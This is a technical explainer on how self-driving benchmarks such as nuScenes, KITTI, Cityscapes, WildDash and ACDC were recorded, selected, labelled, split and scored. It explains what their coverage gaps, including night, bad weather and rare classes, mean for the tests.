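# How self-driving benchmark datasets were assembled, and what their coverage lets them test

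## What happens between the recording and the benchmark

A self-driving benchmark is a set of labelled driving recordings, with a task and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare driving software. A typical task is to find every vehicle and pedestrian around the ego vehicle, the car that carries the sensors. KITTI (2012) was the first large self-driving dataset to combine several sensors with 3D labels. The robotaxi company nuTonomy (now Motional) recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore and released it in full in 2019. It became one of the most widely used datasets. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) published many details of how the company had made it.

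The 1,000 clips in nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, come from 14.8 hours of driving, so an average hour contributed about 22 minutes. During that hour each camera took 43,200 pictures. Annotators labelled two moments per second of the chosen clips, or roughly 2,700 for each hour driven, and about 400 of those went into the test set. Choosing the clips accounts for only some of this reduction, and driving situations also drop out at steps that people don't usually think of as selection.

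### Planning the drive

Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo, write in *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that in industry the work starts with a list of requirements for countries, weather and types of object. Such a list should follow from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers of a driving system intend it to work. Coverage is how much of a stated set of conditions and events a dataset contains, and how often. It depends on which set is stated, so a dataset can cover daytime driving in one city very well and still have almost no coverage of a domain that includes night.

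That is close to an example in Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025). *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* discusses coverage as part of completeness, a property it takes from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It treats route planning as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to meet as many combinations of the required conditions as possible in as few kilometres as possible.

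A list of requirements can't cover the whole long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together matter for safety. People planning the recordings can't schedule most of them. Fong and colleagues attribute the majority of autonomous driving accidents to such rare cases, though they give no figures. Some situations are also illegal to stage and record in most countries. Uřičář and colleagues give the example of a toddler sitting behind a car whose parking system must brake.

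Human drivers recorded nuScenes in two small electric cars, driving through urban and suburban districts at less than highway speed. The recordings therefore contained no high-speed driving, and no later step could add it.

### Sensors and recording

A camera gives dense colour images cheaply, but it works poorly in low light and bad weather, and a single image does not measure distance directly. A stereo pair is two cameras mounted a known distance apart, so an object's shift between the two images gives its depth. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points by day or night; Abbaspour and colleagues put its usual range at 100 to 250 m. The points are sparse, so lidar can miss small objects, and fog, heavy rain and snow degrade it. Radar uses radio waves, works better in bad weather and directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but its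 resolution is much coarser. Satellite positioning, usually combined with motion sensors, locates the car itself, although tall buildings can block the signal.

These sensors run at different rates. In nuScenes the cameras took 12 images a second and the lidar made 20 sweeps, so the makers picked two moments per second at which both lined up, and discarded any clip where they could not find an acceptable alignment. They also cut the top 300 rows off every image, reasoning that this part of the view generally does not matter for driving. They never released the data from extra lidars covering the car's blind spots because the quality was poor. For nuImages, a companion set of single images, they discarded some pictures as too light or too dark. These quality checks are reasonable, but the last one probably removed a larger share of images taken at night or in low sun.

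### Why anyone has to select

Recording is cheap compared with labelling. One vehicle can produce several terabytes of data a day. *Diverse Complexity Measures for Dataset Curation in Self-driving* (Sadat, Segal and colleagues, 2021) estimated that drawing boxes around the objects in one hour of camera data could cost about $150,000, assuming 50 objects per image. At ten images a second, the rate of the clips in the paper's experiments, an hour contains 1.8 million boxes, so the estimate is roughly eight cents a box.

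That price dates from 2021. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues used 3.6 cents a box, the rate of one of the cheaper annotation services, which would bring the cost of the same hour down to about $65,000. Auto-labels, which software produces after the drive, cut the cost further. Griffin and colleagues ran a ready-made detection model over the 70,000 training images of BDD100K, a collection of dashcam pictures. They estimated that the annotation service would charge $46,327 to label these images. The software took about 19 minutes on a rented graphics processor, for $0.29.

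The cheap labels were also much worse. At the setting behind the $0.29 figure, the software found about a quarter of the objects that people had marked. A detector trained on its labels scored zero for both riders and motorcycles, while the same detector trained on human labels scored 0.31 and 0.32 out of 1. The software also often missed small or partly hidden objects in heavy traffic. This was a harsh test of auto-labelling, because the software used a general-purpose model that saw one image at a time and had been trained on images unlike these. Purpose-built systems can combine camera and lidar data, and can also use later frames, which aren't available to a car while it is driving. But the errors were largest for classes that were already scarce, and a total score dominated by cars can hide them.

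Automatic labeling has made larger labeled datasets affordable. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* describes an open collection of 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries. At the 2021 rate, hand-drawn boxes for a single camera would cost about $259 million. Dataset builders still have to choose which footage to label when people draw or check the labels.

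### Three ways to select

Random sampling picks frames or clips without regard to what they show. Like the recording, the sample is mostly nominal driving, in which nothing unusual happens, and rare events are about as rare as they were on the road. Taking frames at regular intervals usually has much the same effect.

A handcrafted heuristic is a rule or score that a dataset's makers write and a program applies. To build a forecasting benchmark, the Argoverse team searched its recordings for vehicles that were turning, at intersections or in dense traffic. A program can check far more driving than people could watch, but it finds only situations that the makers thought of and that their software can detect in unlabelled recordings.

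In manual selection, people look at the recordings and choose which to include. They can recognise an odd situation that no rule describes, but they are slow, and another group might choose differently.

Sadat and colleagues observed in 2021 that self-driving benchmarks had been built with these three methods rather than active learning, in which a model selects the next examples to label, often those with its least certain predictions. They explained that the selected examples help that model with one task. A self-driving car has several tasks, and its developers replace the models often, so examples that were informative for an old model may not be informative for its replacement. Their own heuristic, which scores the complexity of traffic scenes, did better on average than an active-learning baseline.

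nuImages is an exception to the observation. Its makers chose about 75% of its 93,000 images by active learning, using the uncertainty of an object detector with extra weight on rare classes, bad weather and night. They drew the other 25% uniformly, to keep the set representative and avoid strong biases.

Datasets usually combine several selection methods. In nuScenes, people chose the clips, and moments within them were labeled at a fixed rate of two per second. For nuReasoning, a set of 20,000 long-tail clips, Motional used models and people together to search its fleet recordings. Uřičář and colleagues describe a less orderly practice in industry, where teams sample frames arbitrarily and later add difficult cases as they find them. When a paper calls a dataset "manually selected" or "random", the term may describe only one step of the selection.

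### Labels and evaluated classes

The simplest label is a 2D box, a rectangle around an object in an image. A 3D box gives the object's position, size and heading in space. A pixel mask marks which pixels belong to an object or a surface such as the road. A track gives an object the same identity across successive frames, so its movement can also serve as a label. A map records the fixed surroundings, such as lanes, crossings and traffic lights. Griffin and colleagues cite labeling times ranging from 7 seconds for a box to an hour and a half for a full set of masks on one image.

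Labelling rules also remove objects. The nuScenes team deleted every box that contained no lidar or radar points, because such objects were probably hidden or far away. A distant pedestrian who is visible to a camera but returned no lidar or radar points is therefore missing from the annotations. Objects that lidar or radar detected but the cameras could not see stay in, and Fong and colleagues concede that camera-only systems are penalised for missing them.

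Benchmarks often score fewer object classes than annotators labelled. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 classes, but the detection benchmark scores only ten. It ignores strollers and debris, as *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) points out, and merges children and police officers with adults into a single pedestrian class. The follow-up, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), also lists construction workers among the merged classes. Adults are so much more common that they dominate the pedestrian score, so a detector could do badly on children without affecting the score much. The dataset still has separate labels for the ignored and merged classes, and other researchers have since built tests on them.

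Converting a dataset to a shared format can reduce the number of classes a benchmark tests. *DrivIng* (2026) presents a dataset with 12 labelled categories. Converting it to the nuScenes format, so that existing software could run on it, left nine classes. The benchmark excludes animals as too rare and tests the other eight.

### Splits and scores

The makers next divide the data into a training part, from which models learn, a validation part for tuning, and a test part for the final score. If a dataset has only a few examples of an event, all of them may end up in training by chance. The nuScenes team guarded against this for a few broad conditions by comparing many candidate divisions and keeping the one that best balanced night, rain and the two cities across the parts.

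The way a dataset is split can also leave few new places to test on. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that over 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and 40% of those in the later Argoverse 2, lie within 5 m of a training sample. Software that maps the road from live sensor data is therefore often tested on streets it saw in training. When the researchers separated the parts geographically, some methods lost more than 45 points of average precision on a scale of 100. Fong and colleagues advise against the original split for mapping but defend the overlap for detecting vehicles and people, since a robotaxi works in a fixed area and may as well know it thoroughly. That seems right for a robotaxi, but the original split doesn't show how well a detector will work in a new city.

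The scoring rule makes the last cut. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) sets out, nuScenes counts vehicles only within 50 m of the ego vehicle, pedestrians and two-wheelers within 40 m, and traffic cones and barriers within 30 m. A car at 50 km/h covers 40 m in just under three seconds. Within those ranges a detection is correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of a real object of the same class, with thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Average precision then summarises, for each class, how many real objects the detector found and how many of its detections were right. The mean over thresholds and classes, mAP, makes up half of the final nuScenes Detection Score:

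NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum includes five average errors, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (such as whether a car is parked or moving). The ten classes have equal weight, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The formula does not depend on whether a missed object was in the car's path.

Other metrics also miss some errors. Uřičář and colleagues compare two attempts to mark a solid lane line in an image, one too thin but continuous, the other the right width but with gaps. The second overlaps more with the true line and scores higher, although it looks like a dashed line, which has a different legal meaning. Reporting habits can narrow a test further. KITTI ranks methods separately for each class and difficulty level, but Fong and colleagues found that most papers compare only results for cars at medium difficulty.

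### Data for training and data for evaluation

How much these losses matter depends on the dataset's purpose. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why research gets stuck. In a data problem, there is too little data, or too little variety in it, to train a capable method. In an evaluation problem, the methods exist but researchers can't measure or compare them conclusively, perhaps because no benchmark contains the relevant conditions, or because the test is too easy, too small or overlaps with the training data. More data often helps with a data problem, while an evaluation problem calls for careful selection, accurate labels and a suitable metric. The paper describes trying to solve an evaluation problem with more data as a common and costly mistake.

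They see the field dividing into very large auto-labelled collections for training and small, carefully labelled sets of rare cases for testing. They have built two such curated datasets, so they have an interest in this view, but the results on auto-labels support it. A training set that lacks labels for many motorcycles produces a weaker detector. The same gaps in a test set make the scores inaccurate, because correctly detecting an unlabelled motorcycle counts as a false alarm.

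Many datasets are used for both training and testing. In nuScenes, the training, validation and test sets all came from one pool of hand-picked clips. The makers favoured interesting situations, such as dense traffic at intersections, which is useful for training. As a result, the test score is an average over a mix of situations that differs from the mix on the road.

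## KITTI: frames chosen by clustering and a greedy rule

KITTI's makers left much of the choice of images to a program. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, then at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, introduced the benchmark in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012). Self-driving cars at the time relied mostly on lidar, radar, satellite positioning and detailed maps, and made little use of cameras. Many of the datasets used to compare vision methods came from laboratories or other controlled settings. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know how well the same methods would work on images taken from a moving car.

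KITTI has four tasks. In stereo matching, software looks for each point of the left camera's image in the right camera's image. The shift between the two positions, in pixels, is the disparity, and the point's distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the disparity. Optical flow is the shift of each point between one frame and the next. Visual odometry means working out the car's path from its images. The fourth task, object detection, includes estimating the direction each object faces.

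### The car and the drives

The recording car was a Volkswagen station wagon with two stereo pairs of cameras on the roof, one grayscale and one colour. The cameras in each pair sat 54 cm apart. The colour cameras gave poorer contrast and needed more light, so the first experiments used the grayscale images. A 64-beam lidar turned ten times a second and measured more than a million points per second. It triggered the cameras each time it faced forward, which synchronized the images with the laser points. The satellite positioning unit used correction signals to locate the car to within 5 cm under an open sky.

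The team drove through Karlsruhe, the countryside around it and nearby highways, and collected about 3 TB of data. *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013) reports that the recordings total six hours, made in daytime on five dates between 26 September and 3 October 2011. The team left out drives on which the car had no satellite reception. The paper mentions night, tunnels, fog and rain only as conditions to record in future. Most of what KITTI can't test was therefore already missing from the recordings when the team selected frames.

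### Ground truth from the lidar

Ground truth is the set of correct answers that a benchmark scores software against. For stereo and optical flow, it is the correct shift for every scored pixel, which nobody could mark by hand. Geiger and colleagues computed the shifts from the lidar.

One lidar sweep is too sparse to cover an image, so the KITTI team merged each sweep with the five before it and the five after. They aligned the sweeps with the iterative closest point method, which pairs each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, moves the clouds to bring the pairs together, and repeats. They then projected the merged points into the image and deleted ambiguous regions, such as windows and fences, by hand. The distance of each remaining point gives its disparity, and projecting the same point into the next frame gives its optical flow. This produced reference values for about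 half the pixels. The team left the other half blank because interpolating would have introduced errors. Methods are therefore not penalized for errors in the deleted regions.

Eleven sweeps take about a second. A car moving at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time and would smear across the merged cloud, so the procedure requires that only the recording car be moving. The 2012 stereo and flow tests therefore contain only static scenes, a severe restriction for a driving benchmark.

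For visual odometry, the ground truth came directly from the positioning unit. The team chose 22 long sequences, totaling 39.2 km, that were driven at varying speeds and where the unit had worked well.

Most benchmarks of the period used online crowdsourcing to label objects. To get better labels, Geiger and colleagues hired annotators and built them a tool that showed the laser points together with the camera image. This seems sensible for 3D boxes, because judging an object's depth, size and heading from scattered points takes more practice than drawing a rectangle on a photograph. The slides of their conference talk give the number of annotators as 22 and list Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing service, for judging how much of each object was hidden. Mechanical Turk workers also corrected 2D boxes.

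The annotators labelled eight classes: cars, vans, trucks, trams, pedestrians, sitting people, cyclists and a miscellaneous class for things like trailers. Although the lidar scanned the full circle, they labelled only objects in view of the forward-facing reference camera, so a car overtaking from behind has no box until it enters the image.

### Clustering for stereo and optical flow

Six hours of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, yields about 216,000 frames, most of which look much like their neighbours. For the stereo and flow tests, Geiger and colleagues wanted a few hundred frames that differed from one another as much as possible.

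The KITTI team described each image by 144 numbers. They divided the image into a 12 × 4 grid and, for each of the 48 blocks, computed the average disparity and the average horizontal and vertical optical flow. The disparities describe the shape of the scene, such as an open road or a narrow street with parked cars. The flow depends on that shape and on how fast the car is driving and turning.

They then grouped the images by k-means clustering, with k = 400. The method starts with 400 provisional centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so it reduces the total

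Σ ‖dᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where dᵢ is the list of 144 numbers for image i and μ(i) is the centre of its group. From each group the team took the image closest to the centre.

Suppose a drive contains 3,000 frames of open road and 50 of a narrow street. A random sample would include about 60 open-road frames for each narrow-street frame. Clustering puts near-identical frames in the same group, and each group supplies one image whatever its size, so the sample is more even. Some imbalance remains because k-means places more centres where images are plentiful. The image chosen from each group is the one closest to the centre, which is the most typical, so a very odd frame gets in only if it is grouped alone or with others like it.

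The 144 numbers contain nothing about colour, brightness or what the objects are. A street would have almost the same description in sun and in rain, or if a parked car were replaced by a skip of similar size.

Finally, the team removed scenes with bad lighting, such as tunnels. That left 389 image pairs, 194 for training and 195 for testing, so the team apparently removed 11 of the 400 in this step. Those 11 were probably among the few dark scenes in a set of daytime recordings.

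### The greedy rule for object detection

For object detection the team wanted images with many clearly visible objects, facing in many directions. They started with an empty set X and kept adding the image x with the highest value of

α · noc(x) + (1/C) · Σ H_c(X ∪ x)

Here noc(x) is the number of unoccluded objects in image x, α is a weight, and the sum runs over the C object classes. X ∪ x is the set after image x is added. H_c is the entropy of the directions in which objects of class c face, which measures how evenly those directions are spread. To compute it, the team sorted cars into 16 orientation bins and pedestrians into 8. If p_b is the share of a class in bin b, its entropy in bits is −Σ p_b log₂ p_b. For cars, the entropy is zero when they all face the same way and four bits when they fill the 16 bins equally.

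The rule is "greedy" because it takes the best image available at each step and never reconsiders earlier choices. Comparing every possible set of several thousand images would be impossible in practice.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose cars are the only class, and the set so far holds ten, all in one orientation bin. Image A would add six unoccluded cars in the same bin, and image B would add two in a new bin.

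| Image | Cars per bin after adding it | Entropy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 6α |
| B | 10 and 2 | 0.65 | 2α + 0.65 |

The rule picks B if 2α + 0.65 is greater than 6α, which requires α to be below about 0.16. At any higher weight, it picks the six cars that all face the same way as the others. The paper gives no value for α, so readers can't tell how much the variety of directions counted in practice.

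As the set grows, a fixed α also makes the choice depend more on how many visible objects an image contains. If the set already held 1,000 cars in one bin, the same two cars in a new bin would raise the entropy by only about 0.02 bits, and the rule would choose B only if α were below about 0.005. Six visible cars would still add 6α.

The team also never split a sequence between the training and test sets. This keeps near-copies of training images out of the test set, although both sets could still include drives along the same street. The paper describes a set of 12,000 images with 40,000 objects. According to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the released version has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects.

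### Situations that score low

The greedy rule is a handcrafted heuristic that counts a fairly narrow set of things. A child half hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to noc(x). Neither does a mattress on an empty road, because it belongs to none of the classes. A car coming towards the camera in the wrong lane falls in the same orientation bin as ordinary oncoming traffic. Such scenes could still enter the set if they contained enough other visible objects, but the rule does not select for them. The formula also has no term for weather or time of day, though the recordings varied little in either.

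The scoring rules narrow the test further, covering only cars, pedestrians and cyclists out of the eight labelled classes. The three difficulty levels depend on an object's height in the image, how much of it is hidden and how much the image edge cuts off. At the moderate level, which determines the ranking, an object must be at least 25 pixels tall and at most partly hidden. Judging by the cameras' viewing angle, a car 1.5 m high is 25 pixels tall at a little over 40 m. At 100 km/h, roughly the top speed in the recordings, the recording car covers that distance in a second and a half. The hard level includes objects that are difficult to see, but KITTI gives those results for reference only, because people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes.

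### Laboratory methods on the road

The first results supported the case for a new benchmark. Geiger and colleagues ran ten stereo methods and counted the pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than three pixels. The best method, which Urtasun had helped develop, was wrong for 4.72% of the pixels visible to both cameras. Two methods that ranked high on Middlebury, the standard laboratory benchmark, came eighth and tenth, with errors of 19.96% and 33.5%. Geiger and colleagues said in their talk that the eighth-placed method had an error rate of only 2.7% on Middlebury. Middlebury used a stricter threshold of one pixel, though its images were smaller.

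The team attributed most of the drop to differences between the images. Middlebury's laboratory scenes have plenty of texture and many surfaces that face the camera squarely, so methods that trace object edges precisely do well. A road has large areas with little texture and slopes steeply away from the camera, which breaks some methods' assumption that surfaces face it. Reflections and overexposed walls caused further errors. Geiger and colleagues also suspected that researchers had tuned their methods to a handful of images. That is plausible, because the Middlebury stereo ranking used four test images, according to the list of related datasets in KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*. The 2012 experiment can't separate the two explanations, since it tested every method on new images and a new kind of scene at once.

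Averages also hid large differences between scenes. The best stereo method got less than 1% of pixels wrong on its best image and 21% on its worst, an inner-city street. The best optical flow method averaged 11% wrong pixels but reached 59% on one image. Its worst results came from highway driving, where nearby points on the road can move more than 150 pixels between frames. Because the clustering took flow into account, fast driving was likely to form its own groups and so appear in the test.

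### Moving scenes in the 2015 edition

*Object Scene Flow for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menze and Geiger, 2015) addressed the lack of moving traffic with 400 annotated scenes from the existing KITTI recordings, half for training and half for testing. The main new task was estimating scene flow, the motion of each visible point in three dimensions. A pixel counts as correct only if the software gets its disparity right in two successive frames and its optical flow right between them.

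Menze and Geiger could still merge lidar sweeps for the background after removing everything that moved. For each moving vehicle, they fitted a detailed computer model of a car to laser points gathered on that vehicle, points that annotators had marked in the image, and a disparity map computed from the stereo pair. They used the fitted model as the correct answer for each of the vehicle's pixels. They fitted models only to vehicles, so the test apparently left out walking pedestrians.

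Moving vehicles were much harder than the background. Menze and Geiger's method, the best of the seven they compared, had errors on 7% of background pixels and 28.8% of foreground pixels.

### KITTI in 2025 and 2026

The organisers have since added tasks including tracking and road detection in 2013, 3D detection and depth estimation in 2017, and semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) in 2018. The 3D detection benchmark keeps the original split of 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, so developers of lidar detectors still test on scenes selected with the greedy rule for a camera benchmark in 2012.

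The server was still accepting results in September 2026. KITTI allows three submissions a month per benchmark and accepts only new methods intended for peer-reviewed publication. These limits make it harder to tune a method to the hidden answers through repeated submissions.

Methods have little left to gain on the older tasks. The best stereo method in KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012* has an error rate of 0.79%, compared with 4.72% in April 2012, though the organisers refined the ground truth in 2013, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The top hundred methods all have error rates between 0.79% and 1.23%. In 2D car detection at moderate difficulty, the leader has an average precision of 98.06% and the hundredth method 94.77%. With differences this small, a better rank is weak evidence that a method would work better on another road.

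Scene flow is further from saturation. The leading entry in the 2026 table has errors on 3.31% of pixels, compared with 10.23% for Menze and Geiger's original method after corrections to the ground truth. The leader's error rate is 2.09% on the background and 9.42% on the foreground, which implies that foreground vehicles make up only about a sixth of the scored pixels. The overall score therefore mostly reflects roads and buildings, and software that tracks these almost perfectly can still misjudge the motion of the car ahead.

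## Cityscapes: images picked by hand in fair weather

KITTI's images all come from Karlsruhe and its surroundings, while those in Cityscapes come from 50 cities, most of them in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries. Researchers at the carmaker Daimler, TU Darmstadt and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics created Cityscapes. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) argued that earlier driving datasets were small and did not capture the variety of inner-city traffic. The benchmark's main task is semantic segmentation, or giving every pixel a class. Another task also requires software to separate individual people and vehicles.

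The recording car had a stereo camera behind the windshield, with lenses 22 cm apart, that took 17 images a second. The team collected several hundred thousand frames from spring to autumn.

### Manual and regular sampling in one dataset

In 27 of the cities, people chose 5,000 images for detailed labels, looking for variety in objects, background and scene layout. In the other 23 cities, the team took one image every 20 seconds or 20 metres, whichever came first, and gave the resulting 20,000 images coarse labels.

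A car takes 20 seconds to cover 20 m only at a slow walking pace, so in moving traffic the 20 m limit set the interval, not the 20-second one. The 20,000 images therefore come from at most 400 km of driving. Sampling by distance gives less weight to standing traffic than sampling by time would. A one-minute wait at a crossing yields about three images, as many as 60 m of open street.

Cityscapes contains some images picked by hand and others sampled at regular intervals. The regularly sampled images are coarsely labelled and serve only as extra training data, so every test score comes from images that people picked. The paper gives no selection criteria beyond the aim of variety, so another group could not repeat the selection.

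Cordts and colleagues describe the hand-picked images as biased towards busy, cluttered scenes. The finely labelled images average 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles each, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI. KITTI's greedy selection rule also favoured images with many visible objects, so its lower counts probably reflect the quiet suburban streets where KITTI's car often drove.

### Labelling every pixel

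Annotators outlined objects with layered polygons, working from back to front. If a car stood in front of a building, they first drew the building, letting its outline run roughly behind the car, and then drew the car's polygon on top. They drew the shared boundary only once, and the order of the layers records which object is in front. To save time, they labeled holes as part of the surrounding object, so a driver visible through a car window is labeled as part of the car.

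Annotating a fine image took more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control. A coarse image took less than seven minutes, because annotators drew loose polygons that only had to stay within one class and left about a third of the pixels unlabelled. At these rates, the 5,000 fine images took at least 7,500 hours, and the 20,000 coarse images took at most about 2,300 hours.

Annotators gave a void label to anything they could not identify, and both training and scoring ignore those pixels. To check consistency, the team had 30 images labelled twice, by different annotators. They agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% of those neither had marked void. But roads, buildings and vegetation fill most of a street image, so annotators could disagree much more often about thin poles or distant cyclists without changing the total much.

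The standard score for each class is intersection over union:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels the software correctly assigned to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigned, and FN the number it missed. If the software finds 80 of a cyclist's 100 pixels and adds 20 pixels of background, the IoU is 80/(80 + 20 + 20), or 67%. The main Cityscapes score, mIoU, is the mean IoU over all evaluated classes.

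As in the nuScenes score, all classes have equal weight. But large objects dominate within a class, since one pedestrian near the camera can cover more pixels than twenty distant ones. Cordts and colleagues defined a second version of the score that gives small objects more weight. To compare the two, they reduced the correct labels to an eighth of their resolution, enlarged them again and scored them as if they were a network's output. The standard score fell by 9 points and the adjusted one by 17.

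### Whole cities and the effect of the season

Cityscapes assigns each city as a whole to the training, validation or test part, so no street appears in both the training and test images. The three parts have 2,975, 500 and 1,525 images. Each part has equal shares of large, medium and small cities, of the regions of the recording area, and of images from the beginning, middle and end of the year.

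To check the balance, the team trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on the whole test set and on eight subsets, such as images from small cities. The scores differed by less than 1.5 points except when the team divided the images by season. On images from the end of the year, the network scored 3.8 points higher than on the whole test set.

Cordts and colleagues suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days raised the network's scores. To test this, they used the outside temperature logged by the car to separate images from cold and warm days. Scores were 4.5 points higher on cold days and 0.9 points lower on warm days. Networks trained specifically for cold or warm days did better in those conditions but not on the balanced set.

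Temperature is a rough substitute for cloud cover. Trees also lose their leaves in autumn, and fewer people may be outdoors. The experiment does not separate these causes, but season affected the score more than region or city size did, even though all the images show fair weather.

### The deliberate exclusions

The team chose not to record in heavy rain or snow because they believed such conditions "require specialized techniques and datasets". This was partly reasonable, since a few hundred snowy images split across the training, validation and test sets would have been too few for a reliable test. But Cityscapes became the field's usual reference for segmentation, and a high score on it did not show how well a model would perform in bad weather.

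Cityscapes has labels for 30 classes but scores only 19. Its makers excluded classes they considered too rare, including caravans, trailers, guard rails, bridges and tunnels. The unscored classes also include three catch-all void classes. One of these, "dynamic", covers movable objects with no class of their own, such as animals, luggage, pushchairs, bins and chairs. Scoring ignores their pixels, so a network that labels a dog as road loses no points.

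Cityscapes was good training material for fair weather. The team tested a network trained on Cityscapes, with no further training, on CamVid, a small set of driving images from Cambridge, and on two labelled subsets of KITTI. The network beat the best published results on CamVid and one KITTI subset, and came within a point of the best on the other. Networks trained only on Cityscapes did much worse on the datasets that other groups later built to cover what it had left out.

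### WildDash: images sought from a list of hazards

For *WildDash* (2018), Zendel, Honauer and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology started with CV-HAZOP, a list of more than 1,000 entries for conditions that can impair computer vision. They kept the entries that apply to labelling a single driving image and grouped them into ten hazards, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, dirt or reflections on the windscreen, and particles in the air such as fog, rain and snow.

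They then searched dashcam videos on YouTube for situations with at least one hazard and picked about 1,800 frames, aiming for a mix of countries, roads and seasons. From these they chose 70 for a public validation set and 141 for a hidden test set, and rated how severely each hazard affected each frame. The selection was still manual, but people searched using the list, and the ratings show which hazards have too few images.

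Zendel and colleagues trained the same network on Cityscapes and on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street photographs. These were the mIoU scores in 2018:

| Training images | Cityscapes | Mapillary Vistas | WildDash test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8% | 30.3% | 15.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas, similar number | 44.8% | 50.2% | 27.4% |
| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 images | 46.3% | 52.3% | 29.8% |

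The Cityscapes-trained network lost about three quarters of its score on WildDash. Its score also halved on Mapillary Vistas, where most images show clear days, so weather and lighting can't explain the whole drop. Unfamiliar countries and cameras, and differences in how the datasets define classes, probably caused much of it. Training on a similar number of images from around the world raised the WildDash score by 12 points, while using several times as many added only 2.4.

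The test set also has 15 images on which a network ought to fail, including an upside-down street, a white wall and an aquarium. A network gets credit for marking these images as invalid, and the one trained on Cityscapes scored 7.2% on them.

To measure a hazard's effect, the team compared images in which it was absent, slight or severe:

impact = 1 − min(mIoU slight, mIoU severe) / max(mIoU absent, mIoU slight)

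For the network trained on 18,000 Mapillary images, the score fell from 32.2% without overexposure to 17.0% with severe overexposure, an impact of 0.47. Fog, rain and snow had an impact of only 0.03, but this is weak evidence that bad weather hardly matters. The estimate comes from a small part of 141 images, and the team noted that the group mixed heavy rain and fog with slight snowfall.

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presented WildDash 2, a larger edition with 5,032 hand-picked frames from videos recorded in over 150 countries. This time, particles in the air lowered the score of a Mapillary-trained network by 30%, and adding WildDash 2 images to its training cut the loss to 15%. The network and the metric had changed too, but the small number of images seems the most likely reason the 2018 test found so little. Even in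 WildDash 2, only about 6% of frames show fog, rain or snow in the air because, according to the paper, raindrops in still images are often invisible or show up only on the windscreen.

Networks trained on more varied data have done better on the first WildDash. *MSeg* (2021) trained a network on several merged datasets, without any WildDash images, and it led the leaderboard with 48.3%. The leaderboard's metric also accounts for hazards, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the 2018 table.

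### ACDC: the same roads in bad and good conditions

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) built *ACDC* to cover conditions missing from Cityscapes. They recorded drives in Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, with only one of these conditions in each recording. They kept only the parts where the condition was intense, then picked 4,006 images by hand, about 1,000 per condition, looking for complex and varied scenes. Images from the same recording had to be at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart.

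The ACDC team also drove every route again by day in clear weather and used satellite positioning to match each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill the gaps. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as in Cityscapes. As a result, ACDC can score predictions for a stretch of road hidden by snow, whereas the Cityscapes rules marked unclear regions as void and left them out of the score.

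ACDC uses the 19 evaluated classes of Cityscapes, so the researchers could test Cityscapes-trained networks without changes. HRNet, one of the strongest networks at the time, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes. Its 2021 scores on ACDC depended heavily on the training data:

| HRNet trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% | 35.3% |
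| ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 75.0% |

All the labelled images show bad conditions, so there is no fair-weather score from the same camera, and some of the drop from 80.4% to 35.3% may come from the different camera and country. But all four conditions were filmed with the same type of camera, and the score still fell far more at night than in rain.

A good Cityscapes score also did not predict which network would do best on ACDC. Of five networks trained only on Cityscapes, HRNet came fourth on ACDC, behind older and simpler designs. When Sakaridis and colleagues compared four networks trained on ACDC, HRNet came first. They suggest that a large network can overfit to Cityscapes.

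Cityscapes left out bad weather on the grounds that it required specialised data and techniques. The ACDC results support the need for specialised data: DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 47.1% after training on just 100 labelled ACDC images, compared with 38.0% after training on Cityscapes. But by 2021, at least, specialised techniques were not necessary. An ordinary HRNet trained on both datasets together scored 74.8% on ACDC and 81.2% on Cityscapes, and the Cityscapes score was slightly higher than after training on Cityscapes alone. A single HRNet trained on all four ACDC conditions also did better than separate ones trained for each.

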